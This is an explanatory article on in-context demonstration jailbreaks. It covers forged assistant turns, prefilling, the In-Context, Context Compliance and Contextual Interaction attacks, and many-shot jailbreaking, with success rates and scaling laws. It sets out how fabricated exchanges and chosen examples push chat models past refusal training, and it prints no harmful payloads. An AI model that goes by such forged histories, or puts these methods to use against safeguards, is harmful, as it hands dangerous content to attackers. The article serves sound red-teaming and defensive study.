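# In-context demonstration jailbreaks: how fabricated example exchanges raise harmful compliance

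## How a chat model reads a conversation, and who can write in it

A jailbreak is any input that gets past a model's safety training. An in-context demonstration jailbreak uses fabricated examples to get a chat model to answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse. The attacker fills part of the model's input with examples in which an assistant answers other harmful requests, then puts the real request at the end. The method works without changing the model, because language models normally continue whatever text they receive and pick up patterns from examples in it.

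### One continuous text

A chat model's developer first trains it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Further training on conversations turns this "base" model into one that answers questions, but it still works by predicting the next token. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers who run open models themselves, explains that the model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens to continue.

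An application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with content and a role: system for standing directions to the assistant, user for the person's messages, and assistant for the model's replies. A chat template, a fixed format specific to the model, converts the list into one text and adds markers that show where each turn begins or ends and who is speaking. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes modern templates as variations on one structure, with any system text first, followed by each round of user and assistant text. The markers are a matter of convention, and Hugging Face gives the example of two chat models that use different ones even though both are built on Mistral 7B. It warns that the wrong markers would make either model perform drastically worse.

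For many models, the template ends with one more marker, which opens an assistant turn for the model to write. If the software leaves this marker out, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

When the user asks a second question, the software joins the first question, the first answer and the new question, and the model takes all of it as input. Serving software usually caches intermediate results to save computation, but the cache only holds work already done on the same text. OpenAI's developer guide to conversation state calls each request "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes an interface that works the same way by default, with the caller sending the full history every time. Both companies can also keep the history on their own servers, so that the caller sends only what is new. The model still takes in the whole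 history as text, and OpenAI still bills the earlier tokens as input. The context window limits how long the history can get, because it is the maximum number of tokens that one request can use, counting both the input and the answer.

### Why a forged answer can pass

A model therefore has no built-in record to help it tell its own past answers from forged ones. If someone rewrites an earlier reply between two requests, the model receives only the rewritten version. Providers openly allow this. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, defines an assistant message as text sampled from the model, but notes that developers may also send assistant messages the model never generated. Anthropic likewise tells developers that they can write earlier assistant messages themselves. Hidden reasoning, the working that some models produce before an answer,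 is a partial exception. OpenAI returns it in encrypted form by default, and Anthropic's reasoning blocks carry a signature, whereas ordinary answers come back as plain text.

The *Model Spec* tries to limit what a forged answer can do. It ranks messages by authority, gives assistant messages none, and directs the model not to let its own previous messages influence how it interprets higher-level principles. A model that followed this perfectly would be hard to sway with fabricated answers, but OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. The ranking also fits the problem poorly, because it determines which instruction wins, and an example of an assistant answering a question may contain no instruction.

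Role markers may offer limited protection, even when an attacker can only type inside the user's markers. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how far models rely on them. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to detect which role a passage belonged to. The training passages were identical web text inside different role markers, so the probes could learn only from the markers. The researchers then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85 percent on average for "reasoning" with the correct markers and 83 percent with all markers removed. With the entire conversation wrapped in user markers, the same passages still scored 85 percent for "reasoning" and only 2 percent for "user". The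 model's internal representation of who was speaking therefore followed the style of the text much more than its markers. This example concerns reasoning text, but the paper reports similar results for other roles.

Models can sometimes detect forged text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text into the assistant's side of conversations about harmless preferences, such as indie games versus blockbusters, and then asked models whether they had written it. Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9 and 35 percent of the insertions that contradicted its usual preference, depending on where the text was placed, and raised no false alarms. When models were only asked to continue a tampered conversation, they almost never remarked on the change. Much of the detection seemed to depend on surface cues such as writing style and stray formatting,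 which suggests that models infer authorship from the text and have no real record of it.

### Refusal training and learning from examples

A base model learns from text that includes harmful material, so it can produce harmful material too. Refusal training is the part of later training in which developers teach the model to decline dangerous requests while still answering ordinary ones. Meng and colleagues list the common methods: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from sample answers; reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people rate highly; and direct preference optimization, which trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The desired response can be a refusal or what OpenAI calls a "safe completion", roughly an answer that helps as far as it safely can.

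All of these methods adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it continues a text. These methods make harmful continuations unlikely without removing the model's ability to produce them. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) consider it idealistic to expect training to bring the harmful share of a model's output to exactly zero.

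In-context learning works on the same model by another route. Suppose a prompt contains three word pairs, "bread: pain", "milk: lait" and "apple: pomme", followed by "water:" and a blank. A capable model will write "eau". Nobody mentioned French or translation. The pairs were enough to establish the task, the weights did not change, and a new conversation without the pairs would start from nothing. Wei and colleagues put this formally. Given inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_k$ with their answers $y_1, \ldots, y_k$, the prompt is

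$$[x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x_{\text{new}}]$$

and the model predicts the answer to $x_{\text{new}}$ by following the mapping that the pairs illustrate. Each pair is a demonstration, or "shot".

A demonstration jailbreak keeps this structure and changes the contents. Each $x$ becomes a request that the model should refuse, and each $y$ becomes an answer that complies. Such a pair is a fabricated exchange because the attacker supplied the assistant's answer, rather than the model under attack producing it in the conversation. The examples need not be about the same subject as the final request, because the pattern they show is an assistant that complies. They make the model more likely to comply with the final request, despite its refusal training.

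An attacker can present these exchanges as separate messages, each with proper role markers, or as a script inside a single user message. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (Anthropic, 2024) uses the script form, which it calls a "faux dialogue". The first such attacks used only a few exchanges. Many-shot jailbreaking uses dozens to hundreds, which became practical only as context windows grew. According to Anthropic, the typical window was about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, around the length of a long essay, and some models had windows of a million tokens or more by April 2024.

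### What an attacker can set

How convincing a forged history can be depends on which parts of the input the attacker controls. Three kinds of access cover most published work. In local inference, a person runs the model directly, usually from openly published weights. A chat API accepts a structured list of messages from a program and returns the model's reply. A web interface is the ordinary chat page.

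| Part of the input | Local inference | Chat API | Web interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| System text | Yes | Usually, though the provider may add its own | No |
| Past assistant turns | Yes | Often | No, the service keeps the history |
| Start of the next answer | Yes | Depends on the provider and model | No |
| Latest user message | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Someone who runs a model locally controls everything it reads, because they choose the template and all the text that goes into it. API users control somewhat less. OpenAI, for example, reserves the right to insert system messages that developers may not see. On the chat page, a person controls only what goes in the text box, so they should not be able to forge an assistant turn. Dialogue injection attempts to get around this by making the model read one user message as several turns.

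Prefilling, or writing the start of the model's answer, has innocent uses, such as making a reply begin in a particular data format. It also lets an attacker begin the reply with agreement. Meng and colleagues link the success of this attack to shallow safety training, which often constrains only the first few tokens of a response, so a model already past those tokens is more likely to continue. Anthropic now accepts prefilled answers only for Claude 4.5 and earlier models and returns an error for all others. The restriction applies to the last message in the list, so a caller can still write the earlier assistant turns that a demonstration attack uses, including for Claude Opus 5.5.

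Papers label these kinds of access inconsistently, especially "gray-box". Meng and colleagues call an attack white-box if it needs the model's architecture and parameters for training, gray-box if it needs access to the model without training, and black-box if it needs neither. Other security researchers use gray-box for partial knowledge of a system, or for the ability to see a model's output probabilities. Below, gray-box access means the ability to run the model and set its full input, without training it. Meng and colleagues also use black-box loosely, for both people using a chat API, who can write past assistant turns directly, and people using a chat page, who cannot. Listing the rows of the table that an attack requires is therefore usually more informative than these labels.

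### Counting a success

Most papers report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge counts the attack as successful. The judge may be a person, a second language model or a simple search for typical refusal phrases. Compliance rate, a looser measure, is the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse, whatever the quality of the answer.

Compliance rate and attack success rate can differ a good deal. A model that does not refuse may still give a vague reply, misunderstand the question, invent a procedure that would not work, or offer a safe answer that leaves out the dangerous part. Meng and colleagues therefore count an answer as successful only if it is harmful and accurate and does what the request asked. If a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests, its compliance rate is 40 percent. If 15 of the 40 answers are useless, a strict judge gives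 an attack success rate of 25 percent, while a phrase search that looks only for refusals gives an attack success rate of 40 percent.

Success rates also depend on which requests are tested. Wei and colleagues mainly use AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful prompts, and Ye and colleagues use the 313 requests of StrongREJECT, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Papers also differ in how many attempts they allow. Meng and colleagues report headline results after ten queries, and repetition alone can raise a rate considerably. An attack with a 10 percent chance on each independent try will succeed at least once in ten tries about 65 percent of the time.

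Both rates also share a blind spot. They register an answer only once the model produces it, so they can sit at zero while a harmful answer is becoming steadily more likely. Negative log-likelihood avoids this. The researcher fixes a particular answer $y$, made up of tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$, and calculates how probable the model finds it after a given context $c$:

$$\text{NLL}(y \mid c) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid c, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

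A lower negative log-likelihood means a more likely answer. If added demonstrations raise the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in a thousand, a test with a few hundred requests will probably still record no successes, but the negative log-likelihood (in natural logarithms) will fall by half, from 13.8 to 6.9. Anthropic tracks the effect of adding shots with a measure on which lower values also mean more harmful responses. Calculating the negative log-likelihood requires the model's token probabilities, which not every provider releases, and the result covers only the answer the researcher picked. A model may assign that exact wording a low probability and still give the same dangerous information in other words.

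## Attacks with a few fabricated exchanges

### The In-Context Attack

Wei and colleagues introduced the In-Context Attack, the few-shot form of the demonstration jailbreak, in October 2023. The examples don't have to be on the same subject as the final request, so an attacker can use one set for many requests.

The first experiment used Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and 100 requests from AdvBench. Without demonstrations, the attack success rate was zero. It rose to 10 percent with one demonstration, 18 percent with three and 44 percent with five.

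An earlier attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), had a much higher success rate on the same model, 99 percent. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a request. The search requires the model's weights and took about half an hour per request. The resulting strings look like gibberish, so a filter can catch them by their perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. When Wei and colleagues set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request, GCG's success rate fell to zero. The In-Context Attack's success rate stayed at 44 percent because its examples are normal prose.

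The researchers also shortened each example answer to a single sentence of agreement, which left room for more examples. Vicuna became much more likely to open with the same kind of sentence, but then it stopped, and the researchers counted these replies as failed attacks. Checking only for refusal phrases would have counted them as successes.

In a May 2024 revision, Wei and colleagues added three models to the main test and used up to 20 demonstrations. They chose the example requests at random from AdvBench, ran the whole procedure three times and averaged the results. They assessed the answers with a phrase search and a judging model, and a person decided when the two disagreed. The table gives the attack success rates on AdvBench, with a dash where the examples did not fit in the context window.

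| Demonstrations | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen-7B-Chat | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 1% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 50% | 46% |
| 15 | 89% | – | 55% | 79% |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81% |

GPT-4 seemed nearly immune to the attack with five demonstrations but answered about four in five requests with 15, so a test that stopped at five would have missed the weakness.

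With ten demonstrations, all four models had lower rates on HarmBench, a second set of harmful requests with its own judging model, than on AdvBench. Vicuna reached 60 percent on HarmBench and GPT-4 reached 32 percent. The AdvBench examples and test requests came from the same collection, which contains many near-repeats. Some examples may therefore have closely resembled the request being tested, which may explain part of the gap.

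On HarmBench, the In-Context Attack had an average success rate of about 60 percent across five open models, roughly level with GCG. On GPT-4 it reached 65 percent, compared with 43 percent for the best rival attack. Wei and colleagues took the rival figures from the benchmark's published results and did not rerun those attacks.

The idea of misleading a model with bad examples slightly predates the In-Context Attack, which applied it to refusal training. In May 2023, Rao, Vashistha and colleagues described "few-shot hacking" in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*. In their example, a program labels sentences as positive or negative, and the attacker supplies sentences with the labels swapped so that the model learns the task backwards. The paper uses "jailbreak" for any input that makes a model depart from its developer's intent, so making a Spanish translation tool produce Hindi would count.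 Few-shot hacking can therefore divert a model from its task without overriding a refusal.

Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge whether attacks had succeeded, but found that the attack text sometimes misled GPT-4 as well. The same problem can affect later work when the judge reads the fabricated exchanges along with the answer.

### Why a few examples could be enough

Wei and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for why so few demonstrations work. They treat the trained model as a mixture of two sources of text, one harmful ($P_H$) and one safe ($P_S$):

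$$P = \lambda P_H + (1-\lambda) P_S$$

Safety training makes the harmful share $\lambda$ very small but not zero. Harmful answers are much more typical of $P_H$, so each one in the demonstrations is evidence that the current text comes from $P_H$ and shifts weight towards it.

A simplified version shows how quickly this can happen. It assumes that the demonstrations are independent of one another within each source, that the harmful source is on average more likely to produce each of them, and that the final request does not itself shift the weight much. By Bayes' rule, after demonstrations $d_1, \ldots, d_k$ the new harmful share $\lambda_k$ satisfies

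$$\frac{\lambda_k}{1-\lambda_k} = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_H(d_i)}{P_S(d_i)}$$

If $\Delta$ is the average logarithm of the ratios on the right, taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{\lambda_k}{1-\lambda_k} = \log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} + k\Delta$$

Each demonstration adds a fixed amount, $\Delta$, to the log-odds of a harmful continuation. Suppose that $\lambda$ is one in a thousand and $\Delta$ is 1. Seven demonstrations then make the harmful source about as likely as the safe one. If better training reduces $\lambda$ by a factor of a thousand, to one in a million, the attacker needs 14 demonstrations, which is only twice as many.

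The formula also predicts a slow start followed by a steep rise, as in GPT-4's results. It fits the later results less well, because the attack's success rate on GPT-4 levelled off at around 80 percent, while the formula predicts a harmful share approaching 100 percent. The comparison is loose, since a success rate counts requests and some requests are harder than others.

The assumptions are also hard to check. Examples in a set usually share a style and format, so they are not independent. A neural network is not literally a weighted mix of two models, and safety training could teach it to refuse a dangerous request whatever came before. Most importantly, the argument does not give a value for $\Delta$, so it explains why a few demonstrations might be enough but cannot predict how many a particular model would require.

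### Weaker results and better examples

Other researchers had much less success with the plain attack. In *Leveraging the Context through Multi-Round Interactions for Jailbreaking Attacks*, Cheng, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2024) retested it with five demonstrations on 50 AdvBench requests chosen to avoid repetition, and people judged the answers. The attack succeeded on 14 percent of requests with Vicuna, 12 percent with Mixtral 8x7B and 2 percent with GPT-3.5. It failed every time with Llama-2-7B, GPT-4 and Claude 2.

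Cheng and colleagues concluded that the attack suits closed models poorly, because harmful words in the examples can trigger content filters. The GPT-4 results are inconclusive on this point. With five demonstrations, GPT-4's rate was 0 percent in one study and 1 percent in the other, and Wei and colleagues saw it rise only with more examples. The studies differ more on Vicuna, where five demonstrations gave 45 percent in one and 14 percent in the other. The stricter judging and the less repetitive requests could both have contributed to this gap.

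Llama 2 resisted plain examples in a third study too. In *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) report success rates near zero for the plain attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, though it had some success against Qwen1.5-7B-Chat. Wei and colleagues used ten demonstrations to reach 58 percent on the same Llama model, whereas Zheng and colleagues used no more than eight.

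They then selected the examples with an automated search instead of at random, and added text from the target model's own chat template to the examples. On OpenChat-3.5, Starling-LM-7B and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, either change alone brought the success rate close to 100 percent. On Llama-2-7B-Chat and the newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the attack worked well only with both changes.

The next table shows the effect of example selection alone on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The examples in both columns contain template text, and a judging model decided which attacks succeeded.

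| Demonstrations | Random examples | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 58% |
| 4 | 26% | 96% |
| 8 | 38% | 96% |

Four selected examples therefore worked far better than eight random ones. Against GPT-4, without template text, selection also raised the success rate from 40 to 64 percent with one demonstration and from 44 to 70 percent with two. These starting rates are much higher than the zero that Wei and colleagues found for a single demonstration. The difference cannot all be due to the examples, because Zheng and colleagues also used a special prompt around them in the GPT-4 test.

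These figures are limited measures of harm. Each is based on 50 requests and the outcome of three restarts. The main tests also cut off every answer at 100 tokens, so the judge saw only the opening of a reply and could not tell whether the rest would have been accurate or useful. The search requires the target model's next-token probabilities, which an attacker who sees only finished replies does not have.

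Still, the results show that an attack's strength depends on more than the number of demonstrations. Tests with random examples show how a model responds to a typical set, but a determined attacker may look for a much more effective one. Small changes in set-up also matter. Zheng and colleagues ran Llama 2 with its official system message, because leaving it out can make an attack look stronger than it is. In figures they collected from earlier papers, the AutoDAN attack succeeded about 61 percent of the time without a system message and 2 percent with it.

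### Why a chat API accepts a supplied history

These basic attacks don't need the model's weights, because a chat API lets the caller write the assistant's past turns. Developers do this routinely. OpenAI's *Conversation state* gives the example of a knock-knock joke where the developer's code supplies the assistant's "Who's there?".

Few-shot prompting is one reason to allow fabricated exchanges in a prompt. A company that wants a model to sort customer complaints into categories can place several complaints, each with the correct category as the assistant's answer, ahead of a new one. A few-shot attack has the same structure, so a provider cannot block it by format alone without also blocking this legitimate use.

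Invented turns can also improve safety. Wei and colleagues point out that developers can use an ordinary conversation API to add examples of the assistant refusing harmful requests. Developers also have everyday reasons to alter a conversation's history, such as shortening it to fit the context window.

If the server keeps no record between requests, any available machine can handle the next one. Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, attribute this design to scalability and efficiency, and note that storing every user's conversations could be expensive. In Anthropic's trial version of server-kept history, a conversation expires five minutes after its last request. Because the feature is optional, callers can still send an invented history in the usual way.

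### A false agreement to the request itself

Russinovich and Salem of Microsoft used this freedom more directly. Their Context Compliance Attack inserts one false assistant turn instead of teaching by example. In that turn, the assistant seems to have already discussed the target subject and offered to provide the restricted material. The attacker's next message accepts the offer. Microsoft's March 2025 blog post *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* presents publication as a way to alert system designers and encourage safeguards.

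An In-Context Attack shows the model an assistant answering other harmful requests, then presents a new one that the model has not yet answered. A Context Compliance Attack uses a forged turn to make it look as if the decision whether to comply has already been made, so the final message may be just "yes". Because the harmful request comes from the forged turn, a filter that reads only the latest user message would have little to flag.

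Russinovich and Salem tested 18 models on 11 tasks, ranging from drug synthesis and ransomware to a profane rant about inflation. They tried each task five times on each model, counted it as a success if any attempt produced the restricted content, and checked all outputs by hand. Every model produced restricted content on at least some tasks except Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B, which produced none. Two later models from the same family, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, produced it on every task. OpenAI's reasoning models did somewhat better, with o1 producing restricted content on six tasks and o3-mini on eight.

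Most successes came on the first attempt, but the any-of-five rule still makes the results hard to read as rates. If an attack works with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in five is

$$1-(1-p)^5$$

An attack that works on 13 percent of attempts would pass this test about half the time, and one that works on 45 percent would almost always pass, so the test puts occasional lapses and reliable failures in the same category.

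Failed attempts can also understate the true success rate. If all five attempts at a task fail, the true rate could still be as high as 45 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The Llama 2 results are stronger evidence because all 55 attempts on each model failed. If the tasks were equally difficult, the success rate would be below about 5 percent.

The paper also tests each category of harm with only one task. One request for a ransomware program cannot show how a model handles malware in general, and a difference between six and eight tasks out of 11 is too small to rank two models. The paper gives no results for the same tasks without the false history. This gap matters little for a ricin recipe, but some models might write the rant about inflation or describe a fight if asked directly.

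The experiment shows that one forged turn could, at least sometimes, defeat the safety training of models from many developers. The hand-checking makes it unlikely that faulty judging produced this pattern. The evidence dates from early 2025, and the newest models tested included GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it cannot give a success rate for models released since. Russinovich and Salem also observed that a model that had complied on one topic seemed more likely to reveal related details, but they did not measure this.

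It is unclear why the two Llama 2 models resisted. They also refused readily in other tests, but they were not generally immune to false context, as the 58 percent from ten demonstrations shows.

### A history of real answers

Cheng and colleagues, who had found the five-shot attack weak, proposed an alternative that uses no fabricated exchanges. Their Contextual Interaction Attack begins with a few questions that look harmless individually and move gradually towards the target subject. The model's own answers become the context for the harmful request. A second language model writes these opening questions, and the main experiments used two.

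| | In-Context Attack | Context Compliance Attack | Contextual Interaction Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the assistant's earlier answers | The attacker | The attacker | The model itself |
| What the earlier answers concern | Other harmful requests | The target subject | Harmless questions related to the target |
| What the history suggests | This assistant complies | This assistant has already agreed | The request follows naturally |
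| Can the attacker work from an ordinary chat page? | Only by writing the examples inside a user message | No, unless the page lets the user alter the history | Yes |

On the same 50 requests, the Contextual Interaction Attack succeeded 90 percent of the time with Vicuna, 86 percent with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 52 percent with Llama-2-7B and 12 percent with Claude 2. These rates are all far higher than those for five plain demonstrations in the same study. Since the researchers tested only sets of five demonstrations, the result does not show that real conversation works better than a larger set of fabricated examples.

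Further tests on Llama-2-13B suggest that success depends on the content of the conversation. For these tests, Cheng and colleagues picked 15 requests that simple attacks had failed to get answered. Rewording the request alone succeeded 20 percent of the time. Adding one preliminary question raised the rate to 73 percent, and adding two raised it to about 88 percent. With two random, unrelated questions, the rate was only 7 percent, or 13 percent if the request was also reworded. Unlike fabricated exchanges, harmless ones contain no examples of compliance with harmful requests, so their effect seems to depend on leading towards the request.

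When the researchers put both preliminary questions and the harmful request into one message, the success rate fell to 40 percent. The model then received the whole plan before it had written anything, and it was more likely to identify the request as harmful.

An article from USENIX, a computing association, describes a similar effect with Crescendo, a related attack by Russinovich, Salem and Ronen Eldan. The test used three requests about swearing, which led from a general history of profanity to a paragraph containing a particular swear word. When the researchers left out the first request, the model's compliance with the second dropped from nearly 100 percent to 36 percent, and success on the final paragraph fell to 17 percent.

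Cheng and colleagues suspected that models treat their own words as safer than text from a user. One of their experiments makes this doubtful as the main explanation, because answers written by another model worked about as well. They took the preliminary questions and answers from a conversation with Mixtral 8x7B, a model with weaker safeguards, and gave them to Llama-2-13B together with the harmful request. The attack succeeded 93 percent of the time, slightly more often than with Llama's own answers. The two results are practically equal, since the test used only 15 requests and each one changes the rate by almost 7 percentage points.

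Whether the model wrote the earlier assistant turns matters more for defence. A provider that could verify those turns, for instance with digital signatures, could reject the forged turn in a Context Compliance Attack. The same check would not stop an ordinary Contextual Interaction Attack, because the model wrote every answer itself.

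## How compliance grows with the number of examples

The few-shot studies used at most 20 demonstrations. In April 2024, Anthropic tested the same attack with hundreds of examples, mostly on its 2023 model Claude 2.0. A revised version of the study appeared at the NeurIPS conference later that year. The researchers found that a simple formula describes how harmful answers increase as the prompt gets longer.

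### Results with hundreds of examples

Anthropic tested three kinds of bad behaviour. The first test used malicious requests that break AI providers' usage policies, such as questions about weapons or disinformation. The second used yes-or-no personality questions whose answers reveal traits such as psychopathy or narcissism. The third used 568 harmless questions to test whether examples of a rude assistant would make the model insult the person asking.

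An internal model with no harmlessness training wrote the harmful example answers. Claude 2.0 classified replies in the malicious use cases as refusals or potentially harmful answers, and it matched human labels on about 98 percent of 2,000 test replies. It did not check whether an answer was accurate or useful, so the rates below are closer to compliance rates than to strict attack success rates.

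| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| 64 | 14% | 37% | 33% | 31% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

The paper gives no error bars, but the unrounded percentages are all multiples of 1/256, which suggests 256 test requests per category. With that sample size, the margin of error would be about six percentage points for the larger figures.

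Anthropic says the attack fails completely with five examples and works "consistently" with 256. The table supports the first claim, but "consistently" overstates the success rate for these requests. With 205 examples, Claude 2.0 still gave no harmful answer to 27 percent of the deception requests and 61 percent of the violent or hateful ones. Anthropic also reports that the rate of harmful answers was still rising at the longest prompts, around 70,000 tokens. For discrimination requests, the rate rose only three percentage points between 128 and 205 examples, which is too small a change to show whether it was levelling off or varying by chance.

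Other behaviours needed fewer examples. Claude 2.0 insulted people more than half the time after about eight examples, and more than 90 percent of the time after 256. On the psychopathy questions, every model tested, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, gave the undesirable answers close to 100 percent of the time after around 128 examples.

That comparison covers more developers than any other in the study, but it doesn't reliably show how models respond to dangerous requests. A yes-or-no answer about personality is easy to elicit and gives an attacker no useful information. The same number of examples got harmful answers from Claude 2.0 on only 29 to 64 percent of the malicious use cases.

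### The power law

Success rates are not very informative when the prompt contains only a few examples. With one, two or four examples, Claude 2.0 gave a harmful answer to one deception request in 256. Anthropic therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood of particular harmful answers, which falls as those answers become more likely and can do so while successes are still rare.

This measure is also cheap to collect. A language model calculates a probability for each token in its input, so one pass through a prompt with 100 exchanges gives the negative log-likelihood of all 100 answers. Each answer has a different number of examples before it. Averaging over many such prompts gives a curve, which the researchers describe with the formula

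$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ examples})] = Cn^{-\alpha} + K$$

The left side is the expected negative log-likelihood, averaged over different requests and sets of examples, and $n$ is the number of examples. $C$ sets the starting resistance, because the negative log-likelihood with one example is $C + K$. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how quickly further examples reduce that resistance. $K$ is the part of the negative log-likelihood that remains however many examples the attacker adds.

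If $K$ is zero, taking logarithms gives

$$\log \text{NLL} = \log C - \alpha \log n$$

On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, this is a straight line with intercept $\log C$ and slope $-\alpha$. Each doubling of the number of examples multiplies the negative log-likelihood by $2^{-\alpha}$, so an attacker has to keep doubling the examples to get the same proportional reduction. Returns don't diminish this way in the simplified Bayesian formula for few-shot attacks, because each demonstration adds the same amount to the log-odds.

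The law held on all three task sets, and all five models followed it on the psychopathy questions once there were enough examples. It cannot describe a prompt with no examples, because $n^{-\alpha}$ grows without limit as $n$ approaches zero. Anthropic also tried a "bounded" version that avoids this problem:

$$\text{NLL}(n) = C\left(1 + \frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha} + K$$

In this version, the curve starts at $C + K$ with no examples and stays fairly flat while $n$ is well below $n_c$. For larger $n$, it behaves like the ordinary law. It fitted the psychopathy results well even with few examples, though the researchers note that this may be only because it has an extra parameter.

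### A worked example

Suppose the harmful answer is a single token, such as "yes", and take the invented values $C = 8$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$. With 16 examples, the negative log-likelihood is $8/\sqrt{16} = 2$, so the probability of the answer is $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. The second column of the table repeats this calculation for other numbers of examples. The last two columns show what happens if a developer doubles $C$ or halves $\alpha$.

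| Demonstrations | $C = 8$, $\alpha = 0.5$ | $C = 16$, $\alpha = 0.5$ | $C = 8$, $\alpha = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.003 |
| 16 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 64 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 256 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 1,024 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.24 |

Doubling $C$ lowers the probability of the harmful answer in a single-example test from about one in 3,000 to one in nine million. But the attacker can offset this by using four times as many examples, reaching a probability of 0.61 with 1,024 examples instead of 256. If the developer halves $\alpha$ instead, the single-example test shows no improvement, but the probability after 256 examples falls to 0.14, and the attacker would need 65,536 examples to reach 0.61.

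Rearranging the law gives the number of examples needed to bring the negative log-likelihood down to a chosen value $y$:

$$n = \left(\frac{C}{y-K}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Multiplying $C$ by some factor $m$ therefore multiplies the required examples by $m^{1/\alpha}$. If the exponent $\alpha$ is 0.5, an attacker needs four times as many examples when $C$ doubles, but if it is 0.1, the attacker needs about a thousand times as many. A higher intercept could therefore protect a model with a limited context window, at least until the window grows or the attacker finds better examples. Anthropic found that its fine-tuning raised the intercept but left the exponent largely unchanged.

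The formula has no solution if $y$ is at or below $K$. With $K = 2$, for instance, the probability in the example could never rise above 0.14.

These probabilities are geometric means, not success rates, because the law averages logarithms. Very unlikely answers pull a geometric mean down sharply. If a model gives one harmful answer a probability of 0.9 and another 0.0001, their ordinary average is 0.45 but their geometric mean is about 0.01. The probabilities also cover only the wordings the researchers chose, so for answers longer than a yes or no, the chance of complying may be much higher than the law implies.

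Long answers also make the exponent hard to interpret. The total negative log-likelihood for the malicious use cases runs into the hundreds, and much of it probably reflects the many ways to word any answer, harmful or not. That part acts like a large $K$. If $C$ is 8 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, as before, but $K$ is 100, the negative log-likelihood falls only from 108 with one example to 100.5 with 256. A straight line through those two points on a logarithmic chart has an exponent of about 0.013, even though resistance to complying falls exactly as fast as in the first calculation. A small fitted exponent for long answers is therefore weak evidence that a model resists the attack.

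### Model size, topic and format

Anthropic compared models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach the same probability of a harmful answer, and their exponents were larger. Anthropic warned that many-shot attacks might become more effective as models grow.

However, whether larger models learn faster from examples or simply start out better at the task seems to vary between tasks. An appendix to the same paper reports a combined law for model size and number of examples, fitted to an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters. In this law, the exponent is the same for every model and size affects only the floor. The law matched the results on two harmless benchmarks, TruthfulQA and the maths problems of GSM8K, but not on the psychopathy questions.

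The topic of the examples also mattered. Examples about discrimination alone failed to make the model comply with deception requests, but examples drawn from every category except deception worked about as well as deception examples. An attacker who wants dangerous information usually can't supply a correct example of it, but can use diverse examples on other subjects instead. The researchers suggested that a long enough set of these might work for almost any request.

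Deception was a favourable case, however. In tests on all four categories, leaving out examples from the target's own category weakened the attack on most of them, but its success still rose steadily with more examples.

To test the effect of dialogue format, the researchers used the insult questions and changed the speaker labels. They swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". Each change moved the intercept but left the slope about the same. The altered labels seemed to make the attack somewhat more effective, perhaps because safety training had not included them. A filter that looks for the usual labels would therefore do little to stop an attacker with room for a long prompt.

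Later evidence suggests that this result does not apply to every kind of harm. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) tested random substitute labels on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As in the earlier study, the labels did not change the slope on insults, but they made it significantly flatter on three sets of harmful questions. The earlier finding may therefore have depended on the use of insults or on the model.

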